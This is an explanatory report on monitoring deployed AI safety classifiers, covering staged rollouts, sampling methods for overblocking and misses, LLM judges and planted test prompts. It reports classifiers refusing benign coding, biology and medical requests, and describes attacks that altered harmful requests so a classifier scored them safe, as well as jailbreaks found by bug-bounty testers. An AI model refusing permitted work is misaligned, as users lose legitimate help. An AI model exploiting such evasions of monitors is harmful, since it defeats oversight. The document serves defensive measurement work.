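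The new patterns used 21 pieces of information, but CrowdStrike's software supplied only 20. Earlier updates of the same type had worked because none of them used the 21st, and the company had treated those successes as a reason to trust the next update. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) concluded that these updates should be staged as well. Each one now goes to successively larger groups, and the company waits after each step to check for crashes, slow machines and spikes in false positives.

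Cloudflare's failure on 18 November 2025 involved a classifier that scores how likely each request to a customer's website is to come from a bot. Customers use the scores to decide whom to block. The classifier depends on a file that Cloudflare refreshed every few minutes and sent to its whole network at once to keep up with new kinds of bots. After a change to database permissions, the file doubled in size and became too large for the software to load. Many websites showed error pages, and traffic took about three hours to mostly recover.

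For customers on Cloudflare's older software, websites stayed up, but all traffic received a bot score of zero. Those who had chosen to block bots would have seen large numbers of false positives (Cloudflare, 2025).

Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually. Whether a new file was good or bad depended on which part of the database had produced it, so the network kept failing and recovering, and engineers at first suspected an attack. Nobody was comparing servers that had the new file with servers that had the old one. An operator who stages one part of a system therefore also has to compare results by version.

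CrowdStrike's update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques and Cloudflare's was a routine refresh, so neither was an emergency. Cloudflare later wrote that the ability to change its whole network almost instantly was useful but "rarely necessary". By May 2026, it was releasing most internal configuration changes in stages with automatic rollback. Cloudflare (2026) expects that the same faulty file would now reach only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it.

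These cases are strong evidence for a short stage but only weak evidence for a long one. Both faults caused crashes almost immediately, so even ten minutes on 1% of machines would probably have exposed them. It could take weeks to detect that a classifier has become slightly too strict, and an operator facing a jailbreak already in circulation can't wait that long.

Operators can compromise by using a very short stage for urgent fixes. In the example service, 15 minutes at 10% covers about 10,000 exchanges, of which about five would normally be flagged. That is too few to reveal a doubling, but a tenfold rise would be obvious, at about 50 flags. If no such rise appears, the operator can give the fix to everyone and keep the old classifier running in shadow to find the harmless exchanges that only the fix blocks. Some overblocking may last a few days, but the flaw is fixed quickly. The operator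 should decide in advance who may use this faster route, because otherwise every update will come to seem urgent.

### Trying safeguards on a less capable model

An AI company can also release a safeguard on weaker models before stronger ones. If a classifier misses an attack on a weaker model, the attacker gets less useful help, so the company can learn from the classifier's mistakes at lower risk.

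Anthropic staged a safeguard change in April 2026. It had just given a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most powerful model at the time, and was holding back a wider release because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. The company said it would test new cybersecurity safeguards on less capable models first, starting with Claude Opus 4.7. It had tried to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking abilities during training, and it added classifiers to block prohibited and high-risk requests. Bathgate, in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, dates the release of Opus 4.7 to 16 April.

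This trial differed from a canary release because Anthropic offered Opus 4.7 on all its own products and three outside cloud platforms on the same day. Anthropic also described no control group using the same model without the new safeguards. Comparing Opus 4.7 with its predecessor therefore shows the combined effect of changing the model and the safeguards.

The results may not carry over to a stronger model either. Skilled attackers have less reason to spend time on a model that can't help them much, so a low rate of successful attacks on a weaker model could reflect their lack of interest. Legitimate users may also bring harder security work to a stronger model, which could raise false positives. If a classifier relies on a probe, the company has to fit a new one to the new model's internal numbers.

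Public evidence about false positives on Opus 4.7 consists mostly of complaints, and Anthropic's announcement gave no false-positive rate. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises reporting by The Register, reports more than 30 complaints in April from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that the system had blocked harmless material as a usage policy violation. This material included prompts in Russian, teaching material for a cybersecurity course and work on the structure of biological molecules. Complaints had been growing since October 2025, and Opus 4.7 was available for only half of April, so some of the April complaints may concern earlier models.

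Users of Cursor, another programming tool, reported similar trouble. In one bug report, *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a user said that requests to change a setting from true to false or to write "Hello, world!" were blocked. The same request failed more often as the user repeated it. Neither request resembles an attack, so the classifier may have been reacting to the surrounding code or the earlier conversation. In another thread, *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, someone replying on Cursor's behalf said that Opus 4.7 had noticeably stricter filters than Opus 4.6 and was blocking a lot of legitimate code.

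The reports make it very likely that Opus 4.7 had an overblocking problem, at least in some programming tools. Like the Codex bug reports, they can't show how common the errors were. They also don't show whether the new cybersecurity classifiers or older ones covering other subjects caused the blocks. Anthropic could have separated these causes by giving a random share of accounts the same model with the new classifiers running in shadow mode.

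### Looser settings for vetted users

With Opus 4.7, Anthropic introduced its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply for fewer restrictions. Anthropic had already planned in 2025 to give some users access to models without classifier restrictions on output.

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes how the program worked before the company expanded it. Approval lifted blocks on high-risk work but not on prohibited uses. Anthropic expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake and warned that its safeguards might still block legitimate work by approved users.

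Some blocks came from how the program was administered. SC Media reported that the system failed to recognise approved users when they reached Claude through its API. Anthropic ties each approval to one organisation's account, so a person who switches to a personal account loses approval. That may explain some of these complaints, but a system fault could have caused the same symptom. An operator that offers several levels of access therefore has to test both the classifier and whether each account gets the right settings.

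By October 2026, the program had three levels, Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access, and covered Claude Mythos 5.1 as well as the Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) limits individual applicants to Defense Access, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review each new organisation for Specialized Access. Anthropic also widened access by limiting what users can receive. Claude Security customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code, but they see only a list of weaknesses and suggested repairs and can't give the model other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access to the model.

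Vetted users could also help an operator measure overblocking. The operator can run the normal classifier in shadow on their traffic and log what it would have blocked. Most of those flags are probably false, because the operator has checked who these people are. The overblocking rate measured this way would apply only to people who sought approval, and they probably do more sensitive work than other programmers.

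An attacker who takes over an approved account would get the loosest settings available. Anthropic has given Defense Access customers until 15 December 2026 to adopt sign-in methods that resist phishing and to stop using API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model. Until then, their keys expire every seven days.

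## Estimating how much harmless traffic is blocked

Once a classifier is live for everyone, the operator has no control group for comparison, so it has to measure overblocking directly. The operator wants to know the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless exchanges that the classifier flags, but it can only readily see the flag rate, which is the share of all exchanges flagged.

### Why the flag rate is only a rough guide

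False positives can't outnumber flags, so the flag rate is an upper limit on the share of traffic wrongly flagged. When harmful traffic is rare, the two are close. In the example service, 4,910 of the 5,000 flags are false positives.

A rise in flags can come from more false positives or from more attacks. Suppose daily flags rise from 5,000 to 10,000. The classifier may have begun to block about twice as many harmless exchanges, which would mean 9,910 false positives. Or attackers may have sent 5,000 more harmful exchanges, and the classifier caught them all. False positives would then still be 4,910, and loosening the classifier would be a serious mistake. About 99% of the flags are false in the first case and 49% in the second, so reading as few as 50 of them would show which had happened.

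A fall in fallbacks is just as ambiguous. The 85% cut in biology fallbacks that Anthropic reported in August 2026 counts every fallback, so it would include any harmful requests that the retrained classifier had stopped catching. Anthropic checked separately that the classifier still generally triggered on harmful requests and on research that could be used for good or harm. Without that check, the 85% cut would be weak evidence that overblocking had fallen.

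### Judging a random sample of flags

The basic method is to draw a random sample of flagged exchanges, have people judge each one against the written policy, and scale up. Suppose reviewers read 400 of the day's 5,000 flags and find 392 harmless. That is 98%. A suitable 95% interval for a share *p* found in a sample of *n* is the Wilson interval, with *z* = 1.96:

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

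Here the Wilson interval runs from about 96.1% to 99.0%, or roughly 4,800 to 4,950 wrongly flagged exchanges a day. Dividing by the 10 million daily exchanges gives a false positive rate of 0.048% to 0.0495%. Strictly, the operator should divide by only the harmless exchanges, and it doesn't know how many there are. But even if 10,000 of the 10 million were harmful, the rate would change by only a thousandth of its value. The simpler textbook interval would do nearly as well in this case, but it fails at the extremes. If all 400 sampled flags were harmless, it would put the share at 100% with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval would still allow for 99.0%.

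The sample of flags has to be random. Appealed flags are a poor substitute because users choose which flags to appeal. The operator should sample from the whole day. Because retries and automated requests cluster, it should pick accounts first, then take one flag from each and weight it by the number of flags the account had. The operator also has to decide who may read the samples, since they contain users' private requests.

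Reviewers need the policy in front of them because their own sense of what is harmful will often differ from it. For example, Anthropic's cybersecurity rules for Fable 5 classify reverse-engineering malware as benign but prohibit debugging malware.

Labeling flags only as harmful or harmless also loses the most useful information, which is whether the operator meant to block the request. Suppose that of the 392 harmless flags, 300 fall in the safety margin that the operator chose to block, and 92 are requests it never meant to block, such as ordinary debugging. The 92 are 23% of the sample, with an interval of 19% to 27%, which corresponds to about 960 to 1,370 unintended blocks a day. This is the figure to compare with the intended rate, because the total of 4,900 also includes blocks the operator chose.

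Reviewers also make mistakes, which hardly affect the harmless share but can badly distort the harmful share. If they wrongly mark 1% of the harmless flags as harmful, the harmless count drops from 392 to 388, while the harmful count rises from 8 to 12. The operator should therefore have a second person read every flag that the first reviewer calls harmful.

### Following traffic known to be harmless

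An accurate average can conceal a group of users for whom the service barely works. The example service's 5,000 flags could be distributed like this:

| Segment | Exchanges a day | Flags a day | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| School biology | 2,000 | 1,900 | 95% |
| Clinical questions | 50,000 | 600 | 1.2% |
| Routine debugging | 2,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.05% |
| Everything else | 7,948,000 | 1,500 | 0.019% |
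| Total | 10,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.05% |

The classifier blocks nearly every school biology question, but these make up only one exchange in 5,000, so they add 0.019 percentage points to the overall flag rate. The sample of flags would at least hint at the problem, because about 152 of the 400 would concern school biology. A segment with 100 exchanges a day, 95 of them blocked, would contribute only about eight. Eight flags would not be enough to tell whether the classifier blocks almost everyone in a small segment or a few people in a large one.

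Blocking can vary widely by subject. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test, found that Fable 5 blocked all 15 school biology questions and none of 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) describes frequent refusals of ordinary medical exam questions and standard cases of inherited metabolic disease, at rates well above the average Anthropic had reported, which was under 5% of sessions. Anthropic's figure counts sessions rather than single questions, so the rates aren't directly comparable, and outsiders couldn't establish whether the classifier had caused the refusals. An operator can use its own logs to calculate both rates in the same unit and check whether the classifier caused each refusal.

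To find such segments, the operator can use benign-traffic sampling, which means keeping streams of requests it knows to be harmless and tracking the flag rate of each. The streams might contain school biology questions, routine debugging or clinical questions. Every flag in them is a false positive, so the flag rate is the false positive rate and nobody has to judge individual flags.

A stream of traffic known to be harmless can be a fixed set of questions that the operator sends through the classifier every day. Because the questions stay the same, any change in the flag rate must come from the system. But engineers will be tempted to tune the classifier until the set passes, so the operator should hide part of the set from them. A stream can also be live traffic from a customer whose use the operator understands well, such as a homework service for schools. Live traffic reflects what people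 currently ask, but the operator is assuming that it is harmless and should check this occasionally, because an attacker could use a school account.

Made-up test questions can give a misleading estimate of how much harmless traffic a safeguard blocks. *PGuard* (2026) reports on a family of guard models (safeguard classifiers). Most versions wrongly blocked about 14% to 15% of requests in two public collections of harmless prompts chosen to provoke refusals, and the best version blocked 6%. The versions blocked 4% to 5% of real harmless text traffic and well under 1% of real harmless traffic that included images.

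Each language needs its own stream. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) compares guard models on the same requests before and after translation. One of them, Nemotron 3.5 30B, blocked harmless steps four to five percentage points more often when the request was in German, Turkish or Amharic. The instructions around a request can matter even more. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Amazon Nova Pro refused under 1% of a set of biology prompts in four framings and 87% in a fifth. The set included dangerous prompts, so not all of the increase was overblocking, but a stream should still present requests to the model the way each product does.

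Counting repeated runs of the same prompt as independent observations can make an interval too narrow, as the same benchmark shows. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the benign biology prompts, with a published interval of 82% to 96%. That interval was based on 60 trials, which were 12 prompts repeated five times each. If the repeats of a prompt always came out alike, there were only 12 independent observations, and the interval should be about 65% to 99%. The model refused most of the prompts under either interval, but the difference could reverse the conclusion for a closer result.

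Small streams of harmless questions reveal near-total blocking quickly but can't detect slight changes in the flag rate. If none of 300 questions is flagged, the true flag rate could still be as high as 1.3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,800 questions with no flags.

How the policy defines harmless also affects any comparison between segments. Anthropic wrote on a help page that biology was among the categories with its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, and it bills users for some biology refusals partly on that basis. It didn't publish the rates there. The rate for biology could be low even if most professional biologists were blocked, because in August the company still counted virology, toxicology and molecular design as work that Fable 5 should hand to a weaker model, so handing it over wouldn't count as a false positive. Blocking this broadly is a choice,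 since according to *BioTIER* (2026), most of 52 models answered the large majority of benign biology questions, and models can refuse more of the dangerous questions without refusing more of the benign ones.

### Using a language model as judge

People can read a few hundred flags a day. A language model judge given the written policy can read all 5,000, but its mistakes bias the estimated number of harmless flags. Those mistakes are measured by sensitivity, the share of harmless flags that the judge labels harmless, and specificity, the share of harmful flags that it labels harmful.

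Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 95% and its specificity 90%. Of the 4,910 harmless flags it recognises about 4,665, and it wrongly adds 9 of the 90 harmful ones. It therefore reports 4,674 harmless flags and 326 harmful ones, more than three times the true number of harmful flags. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, it follows from writing the judge's reported share *p* as a mixture of right and wrong verdicts and solving for the true share *θ*:

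$$\theta=\frac{p+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

With *p* = 0.9347, this gives 0.8347 / 0.85 = 0.982, the true share in the example.

The correction works only if the operator knows the two error rates, which it can learn only from flags that people have also labelled. Small errors in these rates can produce impossible results. If the human labels had put the sensitivity at 93% instead of 95%, the corrected share would have been 100.6%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) documents a real case, in which a model checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

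If people have to label flags anyway, it's fair to ask what the judge adds. For the overall false positive count, the answer is very little. Lee and colleagues give this approximate standard error for the corrected share, where the judge reads *n* flags and people have labelled *m*₁ harmless and *m*₀ harmful ones:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_0}+\theta^2\,\frac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}}}{\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1}$$

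With 392 harmless and 8 harmful labels, correcting the judge's verdicts gives a 95% interval of about 2.7 points either way, compared with about 1.4 points from counting the same 400 labels directly. When nearly all flags are harmless, a judge that is equally accurate on harmless and harmful flags must be right more than 98% of the time before correcting its verdicts gives a narrower interval than counting the human labels. Sandoval and Topcu's judge, which applied a written policy much as an operator's judge would, agreed with human labels on 92% of exchanges in one dataset and 93% in the other. Flagged exchanges are mostly borderline, so agreement on them could well be lower.

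A judge is more useful for sorting flags by segment and for picking out the few that look truly harmful, so that people can read those first. Its error rates in one segment may also not hold in another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Gemma 4 31B mark exam answers written by a smaller model. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for random guessing, was 0.64 in mathematics and 0.18 in biology. The correction for judge error divides by this number, so in biology it magnifies any error more than fivefold. The same judge scored 0.53 on biology answers from a different model. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for two models gave a confident but wrong result that the better model was worse. Marking exams isn't the same as applying a safety policy, but an operator that replaces its main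 model would be rash to keep using the judge's old error rates.

A safer way to combine the two is to start with the share of flags that human reviewers judged harmless in a fresh random sample. That share is then adjusted by part of the difference between the share the judge calls harmless among all the flags and the share it calls harmless in the sample. Fiedler found that this kind of estimate is much more reliable when the judge is weak. Lee and colleagues object that it becomes biased if the labelled examples contain a different mix of harmful and harmless cases from the traffic. That objection applies to an old test set but not to flags drawn at random the same day. In the example service, the adjustment would narrow the interval by only about a tenth.

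Reviewers should label cases without seeing the judge's verdict. The labelling form in the recommender study displayed it, which pulls people towards agreeing. The operator also has to count the cases that the judge refuses to assess. *BioFirewall* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen 100 stand-ins for toxin sequences and 100 for harmless ones. The model refused 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the others. If an operator dropped such refusals, its sample would lose a larger share of harmful flags than of harmless ones, and the classifier would appear to overblock more than it does.

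### When nobody sees what would have followed

Reviewers can read a blocked request, but they can't see what the user would have done next. The user might have written a school essay or asked for something worse. Payment companies have the same difficulty because they can't observe whether a declined card payment would have turned out to be fraudulent.

The payments company Stripe estimated how many legitimate payments it was blocking by letting a few blocked payments through at random. Manapat's 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, explains the method with invented numbers. Out of a million payments, the system flags 100,000 to block but releases a random 5% of them, and the company waits to see which ones cardholders dispute. Of the 5,000 released, 4,000 prove fraudulent and 1,000 legitimate. Each flagged payment had a one-in-20 chance of release, so each released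 payment represents 20 flagged ones. That implies about 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent and about 20,000 were legitimate. The payments that weren't flagged include another 890,000 legitimate ones, so the false positive rate is about 20,000 out of 910,000, or 2.2%.

The chance of release need not be the same for every blocked payment. Stripe released more payments just above the threshold, where it was least sure, and very few with the highest scores. It recorded each payment's chance of release and weighted the released payments by the inverse, so a payment with a 20% chance counted as five. Manapat compares the cost to a budget for fraud that the company knowingly accepts, such as $10,000 a month. Stripe had two early problems with the method. A payment released with a chance of one in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments, so a single such payment could make the estimates unstable. Fraudsters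 also retry declined cards, so the company had to release or block a whole checkout session at once.

Stripe's later figures are much lower. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, the system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, and about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. Even if the system caught all the fraud, about half the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

An AI company that copied this for biological weapons would take a different kind of risk, because a payment company can refund its losses and cap them in advance, but nobody can cap the harm from helping someone with a pathogen. In the example service, releasing 5% of flagged exchanges would let through four or five harmful ones a day, on top of the 10 that the classifier already misses. Choosing at random for each request would also help attackers who resend a forbidden question, as it does in a canary release. Anthropic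 gave the potentially catastrophic harm from misuse as its reason for blocking nearly all biology requests when it launched Fable 5.

The operator would also learn less than Stripe did, because cardholders dispute fraudulent charges within weeks or months, while someone who gets help with a weapon won't report it. Releasing an exchange would mostly show what the model answers, which the operator can learn by generating the answer on a closed system without sending it.

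Randomly releasing blocked requests could still be defensible for the mildest part of the safety margin, such as requests to scan publicly accessible systems, which the operator would prefer to allow anyway. The operator should then select whole accounts at random and exclude any request that scores well above the threshold.

For dangerous subjects, expert review has to replace release. A virologist can read a blocked request, and the unsent answer if necessary, and judge whether answering it would have given real help to someone planning harm. Experts are scarce and will disagree about borderline cases, so it makes sense to send them the flags that ordinary reviewers or the judge marked as doubtful, plus a small random sample of the rest to check for anything missed.

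Fallback supplies some of the missing evidence about users, because the conversation continues when a weaker model answers the flagged request. The next few messages often make it clearer whether the person is a student, a nurse or someone trying to get round the block. The evidence is incomplete, because some people give up after a poor answer and a careful attacker will keep sounding like a student. Users can also turn off automatic switching in Anthropic's products. A block then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message, try again or choose the weaker model themselves. An edited message is ambiguous evidence, since honest users and attackers both reword blocked requests.

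## Estimating how much harmful traffic gets through

A random sample of flags is enough to measure overblocking, because nearly every flag is a false positive. Misses are much harder to count. In the example service, only 10 of the 9,995,000 exchanges that the classifier lets through each day are misses, and nobody complains about them.

### Why a plain random sample finds nothing

Suppose reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged exchanges and find no harmful ones. This sounds reassuring, but the service could still be missing about 3,000 harmful exchanges a day. That figure comes from a shortcut called the rule of three. If a share *p* of unflagged exchanges is harmful, the chance that *n* random ones include no harmful exchange is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean sample satisfies

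$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 10,000 exchanges the limit is 0.03%, or about 3,000 out of 9,995,000.

Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. In the example service, the rule's limit is 300 times the true number.

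The sample would include one of the 10 misses on only about one day in 100. If the classifier got much worse and missed 50 a day, reviewers would still find nothing on 95 days out of 100. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes the same difficulty at YouTube, where random samples of videos usually contained no violations of the rarer policies. Liu calculates that an estimate within 20% of the truth requires roughly 100 violations. The example service produces 100 misses in ten days, so reviewers would have to read all the traffic from those ten days, about 100 million exchanges.

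Reviewers' mistakes would far outnumber the real misses anyway. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless exchange in 1,000 as harmful, a sample of 10,000 produces 10 false finds, which scale up to an estimate of 10,000 misses a day. Subtracting the expected number of mistakes doesn't help, because even a tiny error in that number would be larger than the 10 real misses. People therefore have to recheck every exchange marked as harmful, as they do with flags.

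### Sampling the likeliest exchanges more heavily

Reviewers find more misses if they concentrate on exchanges that scored just below the threshold. The operator can correct for the uneven sample by weighting each miss by the inverse of its chance of selection, as Stripe did with the payments it released. The estimated number of misses is

$$\hat{M}=\sum_{i}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

where the sum covers the exchanges in the sample, *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and *π* is the exchange's chance of selection.

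Suppose 8 of the example service's 10 misses score in a band just below the threshold, and reviewers split 10,000 readings a day equally between that band and everything else.

| Unflagged exchanges | Number a day | Misses a day | Read a day | Each miss found counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 50,000 | 8 | 5,000 | 10 |
| All lower scores | 9,945,000 | 2 | 5,000 | 1,989 |

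In 30 days, reviewers would find about 24 misses in the upper band. That gives an estimate of 8 a day, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 11. They would probably find none among the lower scores, where the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 200 a day, so the total would remain very uncertain.

If reviewers found one miss among the lower scores, it would count as 1,989 misses and raise the month's estimate by 66 a day. Stripe's early estimates were unstable in the same way. Liu warns that standard formulas also understate the uncertainty when reviewers find few misses in a group. Weighting the sample toward high scores makes this worse, because reviewers then check fewer of the low ones.

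Liu shows that the estimated total is most precise when the chance of selecting an item is proportional to the square root of the harmful share at its score. In the example, only about an eighth of the readers would then be assigned to the upper band, because most of the uncertainty lies below it. The operator doesn't know these shares in advance, so Liu suggests drawing 10% to 50% of the sample regardless of score.

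The image-sharing site Pinterest has used weighted sampling every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company weights each item by its number of views and its risk score. A small constant added to the score gives every item some chance of selection. In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

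Weighting the sample too heavily toward high-scoring items can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the risk score as a weight narrowed the interval by 46%, but using its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself. With the fourth power, so few low-scoring items entered the sample that each violation among them had too much influence on the estimate.

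An operator can also divide traffic into groups first, then weight the sampling by score within each group. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) tested this on six datasets in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. On one medical dataset, the scores predicted errors so poorly that weighting by them alone did worse than random sampling, while the combined method did about 1.65 times as well as random sampling. On two other datasets, weighting alone did better than the combined method.

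These results are good evidence that weighting reduces the number of labels needed, but the errors in the six datasets were far more common than misses in the example service. The rarest of these errors occurred in 0.44% of cases, while only one in a million unflagged exchanges in the example service is a miss.

The main weakness is that the scores usually come from the classifier under test. If an attacker fools it completely, the exchange gets a low score and falls into the group that reviewers rarely sample. Liu raises the same concern about people who learn to upload videos that are hard for YouTube's classifiers to detect. Scores from a different classifier would help, unless attackers had fooled that one too.

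### Reviewing stored traffic with a stronger classifier

A live classifier has to decide before the user gets an answer, which limits its size. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says delayed review can outperform live screening because a classifier that runs hours later on stored traffic doesn't have this limit. The company uses delayed review to look for jailbreaks in use and suggests it could also measure how often people discover new ones. Its search through the contractors' messages after the eleven-month fault was also a delayed review.

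Delayed review comes too late to stop the answer, but the operator can still fix the safeguard or suspend the account. When someone discovers a new jailbreak, the operator can also search older traffic for it.

The stronger classifier must raise very few false alarms. If it wrongly marks one harmless exchange in 1,000, it produces about 10,000 false alarms a day in the example service, alongside at most 10 real misses. At one in 100,000, it produces about 100 a day, few enough for people to read. The operator can reach that rate by raising the stronger classifier's threshold, but the classifier will then catch fewer of the misses.

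The number of confirmed misses is a minimum, because the stronger classifier also misses some harmful traffic. A method ecologists use to count the fish in a lake can estimate how many more misses there are. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the stronger classifier checks the whole day's traffic, including the exchanges already flagged, and people confirm that 88 of the exchanges it flags are harmful. The live classifier had flagged 80 of those 88, or 91%. Suppose reviewers also know that 90 of the exchanges the live classifier flagged that day were harmful. If those 90 are also 91% of all the harmful exchanges, then there were about 99 in total and the live classifier missed about 9. The true numbers in this example are 100 and 10.

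This works only if the two classifiers make mistakes independently. Suppose attackers sent another 50 harmful exchanges a day in a disguise that neither classifier detects. The estimate would still be 99, even though the true total would be 150.

### When two classifiers disagree

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested how often a second classifier notices attacks that fool the first. Leong used an automated method to alter 100 harmful requests to try to make DeBERTa, a small language model trained to screen requests, score them as safe. DeBERTa scored 49 as safe, including two that it had scored as safe before any change. In an earlier test on a smaller set of harmful requests, DeBERTa's scores fell to about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a reviewer sampling just below the threshold would have missed them.

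Leong then gave the 49 requests to Llama Guard 3, which the attack had not targeted. Its scores differed from DeBERTa's enough to raise an alarm on 37 of them. Random changes of the same length raised an alarm on only 6, so the disagreement was mostly due to the attack rather than to odd-looking text. The best single partner for DeBERTa caught 46. Adding Llama Guard 3 as a second partner raised the total to 48, and adding a third partner caught no more.

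False alarms are the practical obstacle. Leong set the alarm level so that about 5% of harmless requests would also exceed it, which would mean 500,000 false alarms a day in the example service. A stricter rule raised an alarm only when DeBERTa scored a request as safe and a general-purpose language model scored it as harmful. With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the second model, the rule caught 41 of the 49, but GPT-4o mini wrongly marked 7 of 1,000 harmless requests as harmful, which still means about 70,000 false alarms a day. Two other models marked none of the 1,000 as harmful, but by the rule of three, their true rate could be as high as 0.3%, or 30,000 false alarms a day.

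These numbers are too high for automatic blocking or for people to read every case. But 70,000 exchanges is not many more than the upper band contains in the sampling example. An operator could therefore sample heavily from exchanges on which the classifiers disagree and find some of the attacks that the live classifier scores as perfectly safe.

In another test, Leong used GPT-4o mini as the main classifier and GPT-4.1 as the second, and gave them 50 harmful requests, 20 of which had been altered to fool DeBERTa. The method flagged only one of the 50 for disagreement, because both models already scored the content as harmful, with average scores of about 0.8.

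That result limits the method because it shows that disagreement measures the difference between classifiers, not the amount of harm. It isn't itself a safety failure, since the main classifier still blocks any request it scores as harmful. But if both classifiers score a harmful request as safe, they also agree, and the request gets through without an alarm. A day with no disagreements could mean that nothing harmful arrived, that the main classifier caught everything, or that both classifiers missed the same attacks.

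Two classifiers are likely to make the same mistakes if they learned from similar examples or are weak in the same language. GPT-4o mini caught 41 of the 49 altered requests in English but only 31 in Spanish. Attackers can also target both classifiers at once. Leong tried this with two versions of the same model. Both had originally scored 13 requests as harmful, and after the attack both scored 6 of those as safe. The samples are small and nearly all the attacks were of one type, so 37 out of 49 is a poor guide to how many misses a second classifier would find on a real service.

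A stronger reviewer can also fail without anyone noticing. Some of the models Leong tested use part of their output limit on hidden reasoning. With a limit of 16 tokens, three of them returned no valid score for any of 100 requests. OpenAI's o3 needed a limit of about 46 tokens to score half of a set of simple harmless requests, but 117 to score half of a set of altered harmful ones. If the operator's software treated a missing score as "safe", harmful exchanges would be the first left out of the count. The harmful requests also differed in length from the harmless ones, which may be why they were harder to score.

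### Sending test prompts through the live system

The operator can create harmful test prompts that the classifier should block, send them through the same route as customer requests, and count how many get through. Because it knows that every test prompt is harmful, it can measure the miss rate directly.

With 300 planted prompts a day and a miss rate of 10%, about 30 get through each day, and chance rarely pushes the count above 45. If the miss rate rises to 20%, about 60 get through. An alarm set to go off at 46 or more would do so on the first day of the change 98% of the time, and would go off falsely about once a year. Detecting the same change from real harmful traffic in the canary release described earlier would take more than six months.

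Planted prompts are particularly good at finding a classifier that is switched off. If the normal miss rate is 10%, the chance that three unrelated prompts all get through is one in 1,000, so three a day on each product would expose the fault almost immediately. The Next Web reported such a fault on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Planted prompts could have ended it within a day or two, but only if the company had thought to test there. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic promised ongoing tests of whether safeguards work consistently across its products.

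The planted prompts have to look like ordinary traffic to the system, because prompts from a special test account may pass through different settings from a customer's requests. The operator also has to exclude them from its other figures. In the example service, 300 planted prompts would add about 270 flags a day, which is 5% of the normal total. The operator should delete any dangerous answers that get through once the system has recorded the result.

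Planted prompts only test for kinds of harm that the operator has thought of. Before Anthropic launched its 2025 safeguards, it applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions, and its classifiers blocked 99.7% of the roughly 10,000 resulting tests. People testing the system, including participants in its bug bounty, still found several ways to extract forbidden information, most of which gave degraded answers. The 99.7% measured how well the classifiers handled known attacks on a small set of questions. A live miss rate estimated from planted prompts likewise covers only the attacks and questions the operator chose, however many prompts it sends.

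### Reports from outside researchers

Outside researchers can find attacks that the operator hasn't imagined, and a bug bounty pays them to report what they find. In 2025, Anthropic offered $1,500 to $26,000 for jailbreaks that worked on most questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It estimated that a good jailbreak would take a skilled person about 50 hours, so the top reward would pay about $520 an hour. For Fable 5, Anthropic opened a program on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, and announced a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

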